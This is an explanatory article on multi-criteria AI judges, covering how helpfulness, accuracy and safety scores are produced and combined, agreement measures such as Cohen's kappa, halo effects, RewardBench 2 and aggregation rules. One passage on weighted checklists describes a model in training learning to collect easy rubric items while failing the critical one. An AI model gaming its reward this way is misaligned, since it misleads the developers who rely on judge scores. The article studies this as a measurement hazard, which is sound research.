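# Multi-criteria AI judges: scoring helpfulness, accuracy and safety together, and what it does to judge performance

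## What is a multi-criteria judge, and how is its quality measured?

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates the answers of other language models. It receives a question and one or more answers, and it returns a score, a ranking or a choice of the best answer. Developers use judges to compare models, because a judge can grade thousands of answers to open-ended questions, which have no answer key, faster and more cheaply than human raters can. They also use judges in training, where the judge's score becomes the reward that the model learns to increase.

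A multi-criteria judge assesses several named qualities of an answer, most often helpfulness, accuracy and safety, before it gives one verdict. "Good answer" is vague, so breaking it into parts should make the judging more precise. Sometimes it does, depending largely on how the criteria are combined, how much they overlap, and how we define a better judge.

### What goes in and what comes out

*From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) expresses judging as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, each C is a candidate answer and R is the result. Judging is pointwise with one candidate, pairwise with two and listwise with more. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller account, in which the judge also receives the criteria and an optional reference answer, and also produces an explanation and suggestions for improvement.

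Many judges are ordinary chat models that work from a prompt, a written instruction that comes with the material. A reward model is more specialised: its output is a number for how good an answer is. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the usual recipe. People or automatic checks compare two answers to the same question and mark one as chosen and the other as rejected. Training then adjusts the model until chosen answers tend to get the higher number. The link between numbers and preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is

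exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the two rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Only the difference matters, so with this kind of training one cannot compare a reward of 4 on one question with a reward of 3 on another.

A reward model scores each answer separately, and *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for judges, takes the higher-scoring answer as the model's verdict. Chat-model judges can either score answers one at a time or compare them in pairs. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the drawbacks of both methods. Comparing every pair among 10 models takes 45 match-ups per question, and among 100 models it takes 4,950. Scoring each answer alone scales far better, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may drift if the judge model changes. Pairwise judges can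 also show position bias, a preference for whichever answer comes first (or second). In a deliberately hard test with two near-identical answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict after the order was swapped in only 65% of cases. The cautious remedy is to run both orders and call a tie when the verdicts differ.

Pointwise and pairwise judgments can also contradict each other. A judge may give answer A a 5 and answer B a 4, then pick B when comparing the two directly. On the first turn of MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, GPT-4's pointwise and pairwise verdicts agreed 97% of the time when both named a winner, but only 70% of the time when ties were included.

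### Helpfulness, accuracy and safety

Helpfulness is how well an answer serves the person who asked. A helpful answer attempts the task, addresses the question and gives useful information without padding. Accuracy, also called correctness, truthfulness or factuality, is whether the answer's claims are true. Safety is whether the answer avoids causing harm, which includes declining dangerous requests. Many safety tests also count refusing a harmless request as an error.

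Helpfulness, accuracy and safety derive from three criteria proposed in 2021 by Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* called an AI system aligned if it was "helpful, honest, and harmless". Its "honest" is broader than the "accurate" that most judges score. It includes calibration (a model that claims 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time) and candour about the model's own abilities. A judge scoring a single answer can check its facts, but measuring calibration takes many answers, so judges tend to leave it out.

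The three criteria overlap quite heavily. Suppose a parent asks how much of a painkiller a child may take, and the answer gives ten times the right dose. The answer is inaccurate, unsafe and unhelpful. That one mistake produces three low scores, so a judge that averages them counts it three times.

Askell and colleagues argued from the start that helpfulness and harmlessness are one condition if failing to act in someone's interest always counts as harm, and that honesty follows from that condition because people value honesty. They kept three words because each draws attention to a kind of failure worth watching for. The criteria overlap even more in later restatements. *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) puts accurate information under both "helpful" and "honest", and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes honesty in a chatbot as valuable largely because it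 makes the chatbot more helpful and prevents harms.

For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three people rate each of about 21,000 answers on five qualities. Helpfulness and correctness correlated at 0.94, up from 0.85 in an earlier version of the dataset. Wang and colleagues suspect the correlation rose because nearly all the newer answers were coherent, which left factual errors to distinguish good answers from bad ones. In this dataset, one rating accounts for nearly nine tenths of the variation in the other. The prompts were everyday English chat with the coding questions filtered out, and the correlation might well be lower on other material. An answer can also be safe without being helpful, such as a refusal to explain bomb-making to someone who asked.

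### Four basic designs

The simplest design lists the criteria in the prompt and asks for one overall score. The prototype is the MT-Bench prompt of Zheng and colleagues, which tells the model to act as an impartial judge and consider factors such as "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail". When comparing two answers, the judge must first write a short explanation, disregard the answers' order, length and names, and finish with a letter for the winner or for a tie. The version for single answers has the same list and ends with a rating from 1 to 10. Neither version defines the criteria, weights them or scores them separately, and neither includes safety. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they largely neglected safety and merged several dimensions into one metric. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) still used both versions two years later in *Arbiters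 of Ambivalence*.

Naming a criterion in the prompt does not make the judge able to check it. On ten maths questions, each judged in both answer orders, GPT-4 with the default prompt judged a wrong answer to be correct in 14 of 20 trials. With a different prompt, which named correctness and supplied a reference answer that GPT-4 had worked out beforehand, it made this mistake in 3 of 20.

A second design asks for several scores in one call. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives a typical example. The judge rates two answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, completeness, clarity and conciseness, briefly justifies each score and names a winner, all in one structured reply. The format doesn't require the winner to be the answer with the higher scores. The design also works for single items. In *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback* (2026), GPT-4o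 rated each piece of feedback on six criteria and returned the scores as a list.

Other developers call the judge once per criterion. For each task in *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional knowledge work, the judge runs 15 times, each time with the answer and a single requirement, and returns pass or fail. Each call omits the other requirements, so the judge cannot pass an answer that fails one requirement because it meets another. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a test of AI systems that support caregivers, likewise uses a specialised prompt for each dimension that a judge scores. Its safety judge runs five times on each item to reveal inconsistent verdicts.

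Scoring each criterion in a separate call costs more than scoring them all together. *RubricEval* (2026) describes a trade-off between reliability and expense. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports prices for both methods. With a judge model called Luna, a run cost $1.84 with one call per criterion and $1.01 when the judge received the whole list at once. With DeepSeek, the figures were $3.12 and $2.00. Separate calls cost only 1.8 and 1.6 times as much because the judge writes something about every criterion either way, and because providers charge less for prompt text that repeats from call to call.

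The last design builds the criteria into a reward model, with one output for each. Wang and colleagues took a large language model and added a single layer that converts its internal state at the end of an answer into five numbers, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained it to predict human ratings from 0 to 4. Because the targets are ratings and not just choices between answers, each number has a meaning on its own. The model had no safety output; annotators were instructed to flag unsafe content, not to score it.

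All of these designs must turn judgments of many qualities into one verdict. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, distinguish two ways to do this. In explicit aggregation, the judge scores each criterion separately and a fixed formula outside the judge, such as a weighted average, combines the scores. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads all the criteria, perhaps with labels for their importance, and gives one combined score. Later work, such as the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model, uses the terms in the same sense. The MT-Bench prompt is the simplest form of implicit aggregation. A reward model with five outputs needs a formula, and so does a judge that runs once per criterion. For a judge that returns several scores in one call, the type of aggregation depends on whether the developer averages the scores or accepts the winner that the judge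 names.

### Where the criteria come from

A rubric is the written list of criteria, with any weights and descriptions of levels. The easiest kind to write is a fixed list that applies to every question. Gunjal and colleagues tested such a list as one of their conditions, with items such as whether the response is concise and whether it contains correct information.

Their main method writes a new rubric for every prompt. A language model receives the question and a trusted reference answer, then produces 7 to 20 items, each labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall. For a medical question, the fixed list might say "correct information" where the tailored one names the diagnosis that the answer has to mention. People can also write these rubrics, as physicians did for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, a medical benchmark. The judge can also write its own criteria before it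 scores, as Li, Jiang and colleagues found in several studies. This saves labour, but the judge then decides both what matters and which response wins.

### Measuring a judge

Researchers test a judge by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which are verdicts from human raters or a benchmark. The judge agreement rate is the share of answer pairs on which the judge picks the same winner as the reference label. This rate is easier to interpret alongside the rate at which humans agree with one another. In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of pairs when ties were excluded, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. The rate can also change substantially depending on whether ties are counted. When they were included, the two figures fell to 66% and 63%.

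Chance is the other trouble. Take 100 answers, of which human raters call 90 safe and 10 unsafe. A judge that labels everything safe agrees with them 90% of the time and has detected nothing. Now take a judge that flags 10 answers as unsafe, 5 of them rightly. It misses 5 unsafe answers and raises 5 false alarms, so it too scores 90%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

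Chance agreement is the agreement two raters would reach if each assigned labels at random but kept the same overall proportions. For the second judge that is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44. For the judge that calls everything safe, kappa is 0. If the labels had been split evenly and the judge had called half the answers safe, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

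The gap between raw agreement and kappa also appears in real data. *Autorubric* (2026) compared two judge models on 2,793 single-criterion verdicts and found 78.5% agreement, with a kappa of 0.53. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on three benchmarks and found that raw agreement exceeded kappa for every judge. The gap averaged about 10 points on RewardBench (a set of chosen and rejected answers) and ranged from 34 to 41 points on MT-Bench.

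The MT-Bench figure probably overstates the role of chance. Norman and colleagues leave ties out of raw agreement but appear to include them in kappa. With chance agreement at one third, the value they give, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to raw agreement of about 65%, almost the same as Zheng and colleagues measured for GPT-4 with ties counted. If so, about 20 points of the fall from 85% to 0.48 come from counting ties and about 17 from correcting for chance. The RewardBench comparison has no ties, so it is the safer guide to the effect of chance.

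Kappa can also mislead when nearly all labels are the same. Chance agreement is then close to 1, so a handful of disagreements can bring kappa close to zero. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for this reason. In one of its validation sets, the initial human labels matched the expected preference on 49 of 50 items. Safety data are often similarly lopsided, so it helps to see raw agreement and kappa alongside the proportions of the labels.

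Some judges are used to rank systems, so the order matters more than any single verdict. Kendall's tau compares two rankings by taking the number of pairs they order alike, subtracting the number they order differently, and dividing by the total number of pairs. If people rank four models A, B, C, D and the judge ranks them A, C, B, D, then five pairs match and one does not, so tau is 4/6, or 0.67. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical. In *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025), a small model that judged search results on four criteria came second on tau in a shared competition, even though it was more lenient than the human assessors. Tau does not detect uniform leniency because it leaves the order of the systems unchanged.

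Test-retest disagreement is the share of verdicts that change when the same judge setup runs again on the same material. Measuring it requires no human labels. Earlier studies that Norman and colleagues cite found that judges repeat more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness, but may repeat as few as 70% at temperature 1. This disagreement limits how small a difference an experiment can detect. If 5% of verdicts change between identical runs, a one-point difference between two prompts on a few hundred pairs may be noise.

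### RewardBench 2

Several results on multi-criteria judging are based on RewardBench 2, a benchmark by Malik and colleagues. It has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and about 70% are real user questions that had not appeared in earlier tests.

| Domain | Prompts | What marks a correct answer | How the builders checked the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | No factual errors | Two language models had to agree, plus spot checks |
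| Precise instruction following | 160 | Meets an exact constraint, such as avoiding a letter | Small programs, plus manual checks |
| Math | 183 | Right result | Majority vote among answers, then manual checks |
| Safety | 450 | Complies or refuses as the request warrants | Rubrics with GPT-4o, then manual checks |
| Focus | 495 | Stays on the question | Checked the method of making off-topic answers, not every item |
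| Ties | 102 | Any of several equally valid answers | Manual checks |

In every domain except Ties, the judge or reward model is given four answers, exactly one of them correct, and earns credit only if it ranks that one first. Random guessing yields 25%, compared with 50% in a test with two answers. If a judge ranked the correct answer above each wrong one 90% of the time, and the three comparisons were independent, it would get the whole item right only 73% of the time. This format may partly explain why leading models scored 20 points or more below their results on the first RewardBench, though the prompts are also harder.

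Ties works differently. A question such as "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers, and a good reward model should score all of them above every wrong one. The score gap between right and wrong answers should also be larger than the spread among the right answers.

The final score is the unweighted average of the six domains, so the 160 prompts on precise instructions count for as much as the 495 on Focus. The average can hide large differences between domains. The best reward model in the 2025 paper scored 84.1 overall, but 98.4 on Focus and 66.3 on precise instructions. The domains resemble the criteria of a multi-criteria judge, but each prompt tests only one quality and has a settled right answer. High scores on Factuality and Safety therefore don't show how the judge would choose between an accurate answer that is somewhat risky and a safe one that is somewhat wrong.

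### Three senses of "better"

A claim that multi-criteria scoring makes a judge better can mean that the judge's verdicts match reference labels more closely, which agreement rates, kappa, tau and RewardBench 2 all measure. These labels have limits, because most benchmarks record what the majority of raters preferred, and questions that divide people have no single correct label. Radharapu and colleagues collected such questions, including moral dilemmas and matters of taste, and found that models that stay fairly neutral when answering them tend to pick a side when judging.

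"Better" can also mean more repeatable, but a judge can be highly repeatable and still be wrong. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, was the most stable judge in the study by Norman and colleagues, scoring 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect repetition. But it changed 19% of its MT-Bench verdicts when the order of the two answers was swapped, and its kappa was only 0.29 on JudgeBench, where the labels reflect objective correctness. Agreement between different judges can also mislead. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three judge models and three human annotators scored analyses of human rights cases. The models agreed with one another far more than the humans did (0.41 against 0.09 to 0.14 on chance-corrected coefficients), but their shared pattern differed from the human consensus.

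A judge's quality can also mean its usefulness as a training signal, so that a judge is better if the model trained on its scores turns out better. Malik and colleagues found that the reward model with the top benchmark score may not be the best one for training. Results can fall sharply when the reward model and the model in training are built from different base models. Training also tests a judge in a way that a benchmark does not, because the model in training learns to repeat whatever raises its score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how this goes wrong with a weighted checklist. An answer that misses the one critical item can make up the lost reward by meeting several easy ones, and a model that learns to do this will score higher and higher with answers that fail on the most important point.

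## Can a judge keep the criteria apart when it scores them together?

A weighted checklist works only if each score measures its own criterion. The halo effect interferes with this because a general impression of an answer makes its separate scores more alike. Edward Thorndike described the effect in human raters in 1920. An AI judge shows it when it rates an answer as accurate and safe merely because the answer is fluent and well organised.

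How much information this costs depends on how closely the scores move together. If k scores have the same spread and an average correlation of r, their mean is worth about as much as the mean of

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

uncorrelated scores. Five uncorrelated scores are worth five. At a correlation of 0.5 they are worth 1.7, and at 0.93 they are worth 1.06. The choice of weights then hardly matters, because any weighted average of five near-identical scores gives the same result. A minimum safety score does little good either, since an answer that the judge likes in general will pass it.

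### Does the verdict follow from the scores?

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested four judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions from users of a chatbot comparison site. In a single call, each judge compared a model's answer with a baseline model's answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. For each criterion, it wrote a brief justification and chose one of five verdicts, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Each judge was instructed not to mix criteria, and to consider how much each criterion should count for the particular question before giving its overall verdict on the same five-step scale.

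Feuer and colleagues turned the verdicts into numbers from 1 to 5 and fitted a regression:

o = β₀ + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + β₃f₃ + β₄f₄ + β₅f₅ + ε

Here o is the overall verdict, each f is a criterion score, each β is the weight that fits best across all the judgments, and ε is the error. R² is the share of the variation in the overall verdict that the formula reproduces. A second version added the square of each score and the product of each pair of scores, in case the judge combined the criteria in a more complex way. The unexplained share is the share of the variation that this second version does not reproduce.

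| Judge | R², simple formula | R², with squares and products | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.74 | 26% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.52 | 0.55 | 45% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.46 | 0.48 | 52% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.37–0.38 | 0.39–0.40 | 60–61% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.26 | 0.29 | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.07–0.10 | 0.10–0.13 | 87–91% |

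Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges do not follow the rubric they were given. But some of the variance that the criterion scores leave unexplained has other causes. The prompt asked judges to weight the criteria to suit each question, while the analysis fits one set of weights to all 500. A judge that gives most weight to correctness in a maths problem and to style in a poem is following instructions, but its R² falls. Failed replies also add some noise, because the software recorded "no preference" when it could not find a score. This affected under 0.1% of GPT-4o-mini's scores but 13% to 17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's without reasoning. These two effects seem unlikely to account for the 90% of variance left unexplained for that judge, so its verdicts probably did have little to do with its own criterion scores.

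This isn't evidence of halo, however, because halo raises R². If one impression drove all six scores, they would rise and fall together and the regression would fit almost perfectly.

### Halo, or answers that are good all round?

The same study's evidence for halo is the high correlation between criteria. Averaged over the four judges, most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93, where 1 means that both criteria produce the same ranking. Feuer and colleagues use the term "factor collapse" for this tendency of judges to treat supposedly distinct criteria as nearly interchangeable.

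High correlations would also appear if the answers really were good or bad all round, and there is reason to think many were. The first set of models ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. On a hard question, OPT-125M is likely to give an answer that is wrong, incomplete and badly written, and even a judge with no halo effect would score it low on every criterion. The rubric also ties the criteria together. Its definition of correctness includes following instructions about style and formatting, and its hint that short answers typically score higher on correctness is repeated under conciseness. Human ratings show similar correlations, such as 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2.

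The 0.93 correlation is also hard to reconcile with verdicts that the criteria barely predict, because a judge that prefers answer A on all five criteria should normally prefer it overall. The two results fit together better if the correlations compare models' average scores while the regression uses single judgments, but Feuer and colleagues do not make this clear. Averaging over hundreds of questions removes most of the noise in single judgments and leaves the broad differences between strong and weak models. The effect can be large. In their own results, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation after conversion to Elo-style ratings, which put models on one scale according to their wins and losses. However, a formula with five weights can easily produce a close fit when there are only about a dozen models.

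Safety was the least reliable criterion. Feuer and colleagues measured reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which here reflects how consistently a criterion separates the same models from one question to the next. Alpha was about 0.90 or higher for correctness, completeness and style, but lower for safety with some judges. GPT-3.5-Turbo also gave no usable score in 33% of its safety judgments, compared with 0.1% for correctness, often because it wrote "N/A" for safety.

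A low alpha may be due more to the answers than to the judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes this objection to a study with the same design. Reliability of this kind is the variance in true quality divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the judge's errors. If the error variance is 1, reliability is 0.90 when true quality has a variance of 9 across the answers, but only 0.50 when it has a variance of 1. If few of the 500 questions invite a dangerous answer, nearly all answers will be about equally safe, and alpha for safety will be low however careful the judge is. The missing scores are a more direct sign of trouble, though "N/A" may be a sensible reply to a question where nothing could go wrong.

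Feuer and colleagues also tested whether the single call caused the failures by scoring correctness, conciseness and style one at a time. The scores changed dramatically but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same, which they take to mean that scoring everything at once did not cause the failures. This is a weak test of halo, because models as far apart as OPT-125M and GPT-4 would keep much the same order even if halo were strong. The correlations between the isolated scores would have been more informative. The test also left out completeness and safety.

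The four judges date from 2024 and early 2025, several model generations ago, so the percentages are a poor guide to current judges. We also can't tell from the 0.93 how much of the overlap the judge causes.

### Taking out real quality

Isolating halo requires removing the part of the correlation that comes from the answers themselves. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) did this for student essays, using methods that exam researchers developed for human markers. Twelve judges, including several versions of Claude, Amazon's Nova and Meta's Llama, each marked 977 Portuguese essays three times on the five competencies of ENEM, Brazil's school-leaving exam. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data.

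The analysis starts with a many-facet Rasch model, a statistical model that predicts each mark from the essay, the marker and the competency:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τₖ

The left side is the log-odds that an essay gets mark k rather than the mark just below it. On the right, θ is the essay's quality, α the judge's severity, δ the competency's difficulty, ρ the effect of the particular run and τₖ the difficulty of reaching mark k. A better essay, a more lenient judge or an easier competency raises the expected mark.

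The residual is then the actual mark minus the expected mark, divided by the spread that the model predicts. Suppose the expected mark for an essay is 120 on both grammar and argument, and the judge gives 160 on both. Both residuals are positive. If the judge repeatedly marks above the prediction on both competencies for some essays and below it on both for others, the residuals correlate. Residual halo is the average of these correlations over the ten pairs of competencies. Raw correlations between marks are not a substitute. They ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 for the judges and from 0.54 to 0.74 for trained human markers on other essays, and Sunkavalli attributes them mainly to real ability, since students who write well in one respect tend to write well in others.

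The judges' residual halo averaged 0.26. All six Claude models fell between 0.15 and 0.22, while Nova 2 Lite reached 0.49. Newer versions were not reliably better. Halo fell from 0.38 to 0.16 between Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, but rose from 0.25 to 0.49 between Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite.

Sunkavalli also compared the judges with trained human markers of English essays from ASAP, an older public collection. When 11 of the judges marked the same essays on the same traits, the human markers showed more halo than the judges. A first comparison had suggested the opposite, with a pooled figure of 0.15 for the human markers, but the judges in that comparison had marked Portuguese essays on a different rubric.

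| English essay set | Median judge halo | Halo of the two human markers |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The human markers scored between 0.00 and 0.26 when the model was fitted to their marks alone, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when the judges' marks were added, although their own marks had not changed. A plausible reason is that θ, the model's estimate of essay quality, is based on everyone's marks. With 11 judges and two people, it mostly reflects what the judges think of the essay. A person who disagrees with them about an essay as a whole then differs from the model's prediction on every trait at once, which counts as halo. An impression that all the judges share, such as a preference for polished prose, is counted as part of the essay's quality.

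So the second comparison may make the judges look better than they are, although it matches the essays and the rubric. Sunkavalli ran it only after seeing the first result and regards the question as unresolved. The audit does establish that the judges' marks across criteria reflect a moderate common impression beyond the essay's estimated quality, and that the size of this effect differs greatly between models. The judges in this study could return only marks, and judges that explain each score before giving it might behave differently.

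### When the criteria point in opposite directions

Another way to separate halo from real quality is to pick answers that people consider better on one criterion and worse on another. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of this kind for multimodal judges, which assess answers about images. It has 425 prompts, each with two answers, and 1,425 human preferences, each on a single criterion. On 315 of the prompts, the preferred answer differs between at least two criteria. The criteria do not cover safety. For open-ended tasks such as image description, they include completeness, factuality and creativity. For reasoning tasks such as maths problems, they include logic and efficiency, and the two answers are either both correct or both wrong.

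Xiong and colleagues tested 25 judges, asking about one criterion per call, and used three measures.

| Measure | What it counts | Best judge, open-ended | Best judge, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralistic accuracy | Prompts on which the judge gets every criterion right | 33% (o4-mini) | 53% (o4-mini) |
| Trade-off sensitivity | Prompts with a conflict on which the judge prefers different answers for at least one pair of conflicting criteria | 67% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 84% (GPT-4o) |
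| Conflict matching rate | Pairs of conflicting criteria on which the judge gets both right | 45% (GPT-4o) | 66% (o4-mini) |

Pluralistic accuracy is low mostly because a judge must get every criterion right on the same prompt. On open-ended tasks, o4-mini was right on 70% of single criteria. With 3.3 criteria per prompt, independent errors would leave about 30% of prompts entirely right, close to the 33% it achieved.

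Trade-off sensitivity is better evidence of halo. A judge fails on a prompt when it prefers the same answer on every criterion although people do not. The prompts with conflicts seem to have about three criteria on average. With three criteria, a judge that tossed a coin for each would pass 75% of the time, and a judge that was right on each 70% of the time, with independent errors, would pass 79% of the time. On the open-ended tasks o4-mini passed 65% of the time, and no judge did better than 67%. Even strong judges therefore preferred one answer throughout more often than independent errors would explain, although they saw only one criterion at a time. On the reasoning tasks, independent errors would give o4-mini a pass rate of about 85%, and it scored 83%, so there is no sign of the effect there, perhaps because logic and efficiency are easier to tell apart than creativity and clarity.

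Training on overall preferences can make the problem worse, though it doesn't always. UnifiedReward, a judge built on the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had a trade-off sensitivity of 17% on open-ended tasks and 22% on reasoning tasks, compared with 36% and 66% for the original model. R1-Reward, another judge built on the same model, scored 46% on open-ended tasks and slightly below the original on reasoning tasks. Xiong and colleagues conclude that a judge needs training on separate criteria to follow them.

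These cases are deliberately hard. The builders discarded answer pairs when three strong judges agreed on overall quality, and mainly kept prompts where the criteria conflict. In ordinary use the criteria will usually favor the same answer, so a judge with a strong halo effect will appear to work well.

### One call or several?

Separate calls seem to reduce halo, but they cannot remove it completely because the judge still reads the whole answer each time. Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper judges mark 125 essays again with one call per competency. Median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. The test did not show whether the marks also moved closer to those of human markers.

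*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compares the accuracy of scoring criteria together and separately, using three language-model judges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The test covered 5,003 criterion judgments from nine sets of human-labelled material, including essays, chatbot answers and medical conversations. Only four of the 27 comparisons, one for each judge on each set, showed a clear difference. Scoring everything in one call raised accuracy on ELLIPSE, a set of essays by English learners, by 5.9 points for Luna and 6.1 for Gemini. It lowered Luna's accuracy by 5.3 points on long answers to everyday questions and Gemini's by 4.5 on HelpSteer2. After correction for the number of comparisons, the two gains on ELLIPSE remained significant, while the evidence for Luna's loss depended on the statistical test.

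| Judge | Accuracy, one call minus separate calls | The same without ELLIPSE | Verdicts that differ between methods | Verdicts that change when the one-call run is repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | +1.5 points | −0.5 | 24% | 14% |
| Gemini | +1.4 points | −0.7 | 12% | 7% |
| DeepSeek | +0.3 points | +1.2 | 23% | 12% |

None of the differences in the third column is distinguishable from zero. All three judges marked the ELLIPSE essays far too harshly. Luna and Gemini became somewhat less harsh when they saw the whole rubric, which probably explains some of the gains on ELLIPSE, but Luna still matched the human label only 20% of the time.

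The last two columns show that the method affects individual verdicts, since switching from separate calls to a single call changes more of them than a plain repeat does. Accuracy hardly changes because about as many verdicts become wrong as become right. The two sets of runs were eight days apart, so an unannounced update to a model could explain part of the effect.

The decision models in the same study always read the whole rubric at once. They return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. In four of 27 comparisons, one of them, Jev, was significantly less accurate than a language-model judge that scored each criterion in a separate call. It was significantly more accurate in four others, and it cost a small fraction as much. The judges also tended to make mistakes on the same material. When Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer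 96% of the time with separate calls and 97% with one call. If their errors were independent, the figure would have been about 50%. Scoring the criteria separately therefore did little to remove these shared mistakes.

A newer benchmark gives even less reason to expect separate calls to improve judging. For *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human preferences on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, for relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. They tested 12 judges with one call for all the criteria and with a separate call for each, and scored them by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to "A is better", "B is better" and "tie" however rare each is. Separate calls made little difference on average when the judges gave only a verdict. When the judges had to write a reason before each verdict, all 12 scored lower with separate calls.

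Scoring each criterion in a separate call has little chance to help on this material, because people preferred different answers on different criteria in only 10% of pairs. The results do hint at a halo effect, where a judge's general preference for an answer influences its safety verdict. Human raters saw no difference in safety in 95% of pairs, so a judge should usually call a tie on safety even when one answer is better overall. With all the criteria in one call, GPT-4o-mini scored 48 on overall quality, about level with the best judges, but only 19 on safety. Always answering "tie" on safety would have scored 39, and eight of the 12 judges scored lower than that. A halo effect would produce this pattern, but so would exaggerating trivial differences in safety.

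Separate calls also cost more, and the gap grows with the number of criteria. In the decision-model study, Gemini's separate calls cost 1.3 times as much as a single call when each item had two criteria, and 2.5 times as much when each had ten.

Scoring each criterion in a separate call can be faster than scoring them together, because the calls can run at the same time. Burleigh (2025), in *Using a multi-threaded prompt architecture to speed up LLM Judge evaluation*, scored two answers to each of 32 MT-Bench questions on six criteria, once in a single call and once in six parallel calls. The parallel version typically took 38% less time, but used 241% more input tokens (the units of text by which providers charge) and 140% more output tokens. Burleigh expected its judgments to be as good or better but did not measure their quality.

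Burleigh advises scoring criteria in separate calls when their scores are uncorrelated, since the judge then loses nothing by not seeing them together. The six criteria in the experiment, which include helpfulness, relevance and accuracy, were supposed to meet this condition, but Burleigh does not report their correlations, and the HelpSteer2 ratings suggest that some of them overlap heavily. The correlations used for this test should come from separate calls, because halo inflates those from a single call and may make criteria that a judge could keep apart look inseparable.

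## What rules turn several scores into one verdict?

Even a judge that scores each criterion with no influence from the others produces only a list of scores, and the rule for combining them into a verdict can decide which answer wins. Suppose two answers are each scored from 0 to 1. Answer A gets 0.95 for helpfulness, 0.90 for accuracy and 0.40 for safety. Answer B gets 0.60, 0.80 and 0.80. A is much more helpful and slightly more accurate, but B is much safer.

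| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.750 | 0.733 | A |
| Product | 0.342 | 0.384 | B |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.60 | B |
| Average with a safety gate at 0.5 | 0 | 0.733 | B |
| Strict priority order, safety first | 0.40 | 0.80 | B |
| Majority vote across criteria | 2 votes | 1 vote | A |
| Pareto dominance | – | – | None |

### Weighted sums

The most common rule multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

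R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Here each s is a criterion score, each w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, the result is the plain average, and A wins. If safety's weight rises to 0.4 and helpfulness and accuracy get 0.3 each, B wins, 0.740 to 0.715. As long as helpfulness and accuracy have equal weights, the winner changes once safety's weight passes 0.36, just above the third it has in the plain average. Developers usually set the weights by hand, but they can also estimate them from human preferences.

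A weighted sum lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. With equal weights, an answer that scores 0 on safety and 1 on both helpfulness and accuracy still gets 0.667. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) object to the plain sum in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* because good work on less important criteria can offset a failure on an essential one.

Many rubrics also contain penalty items, which have negative weights and describe things an answer should not do. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the standard formula:

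R = clip(Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ positive wᵢ)

The denominator includes only the positive weights, so an answer that meets every requirement and triggers no penalty scores 1. The clip turns any negative total into 0.

Suppose we rewrite safety as a penalty for being unsafe, with a weight of −1. A is then 0.60 unsafe and B is 0.20 unsafe, and the totals are 0.625 and 0.600. A still wins, as it does with the plain average, because reversing a criterion shifts every answer's total by the same amount. Doubling the penalty gives safety more weight, and B then wins by 0.500 to 0.325.

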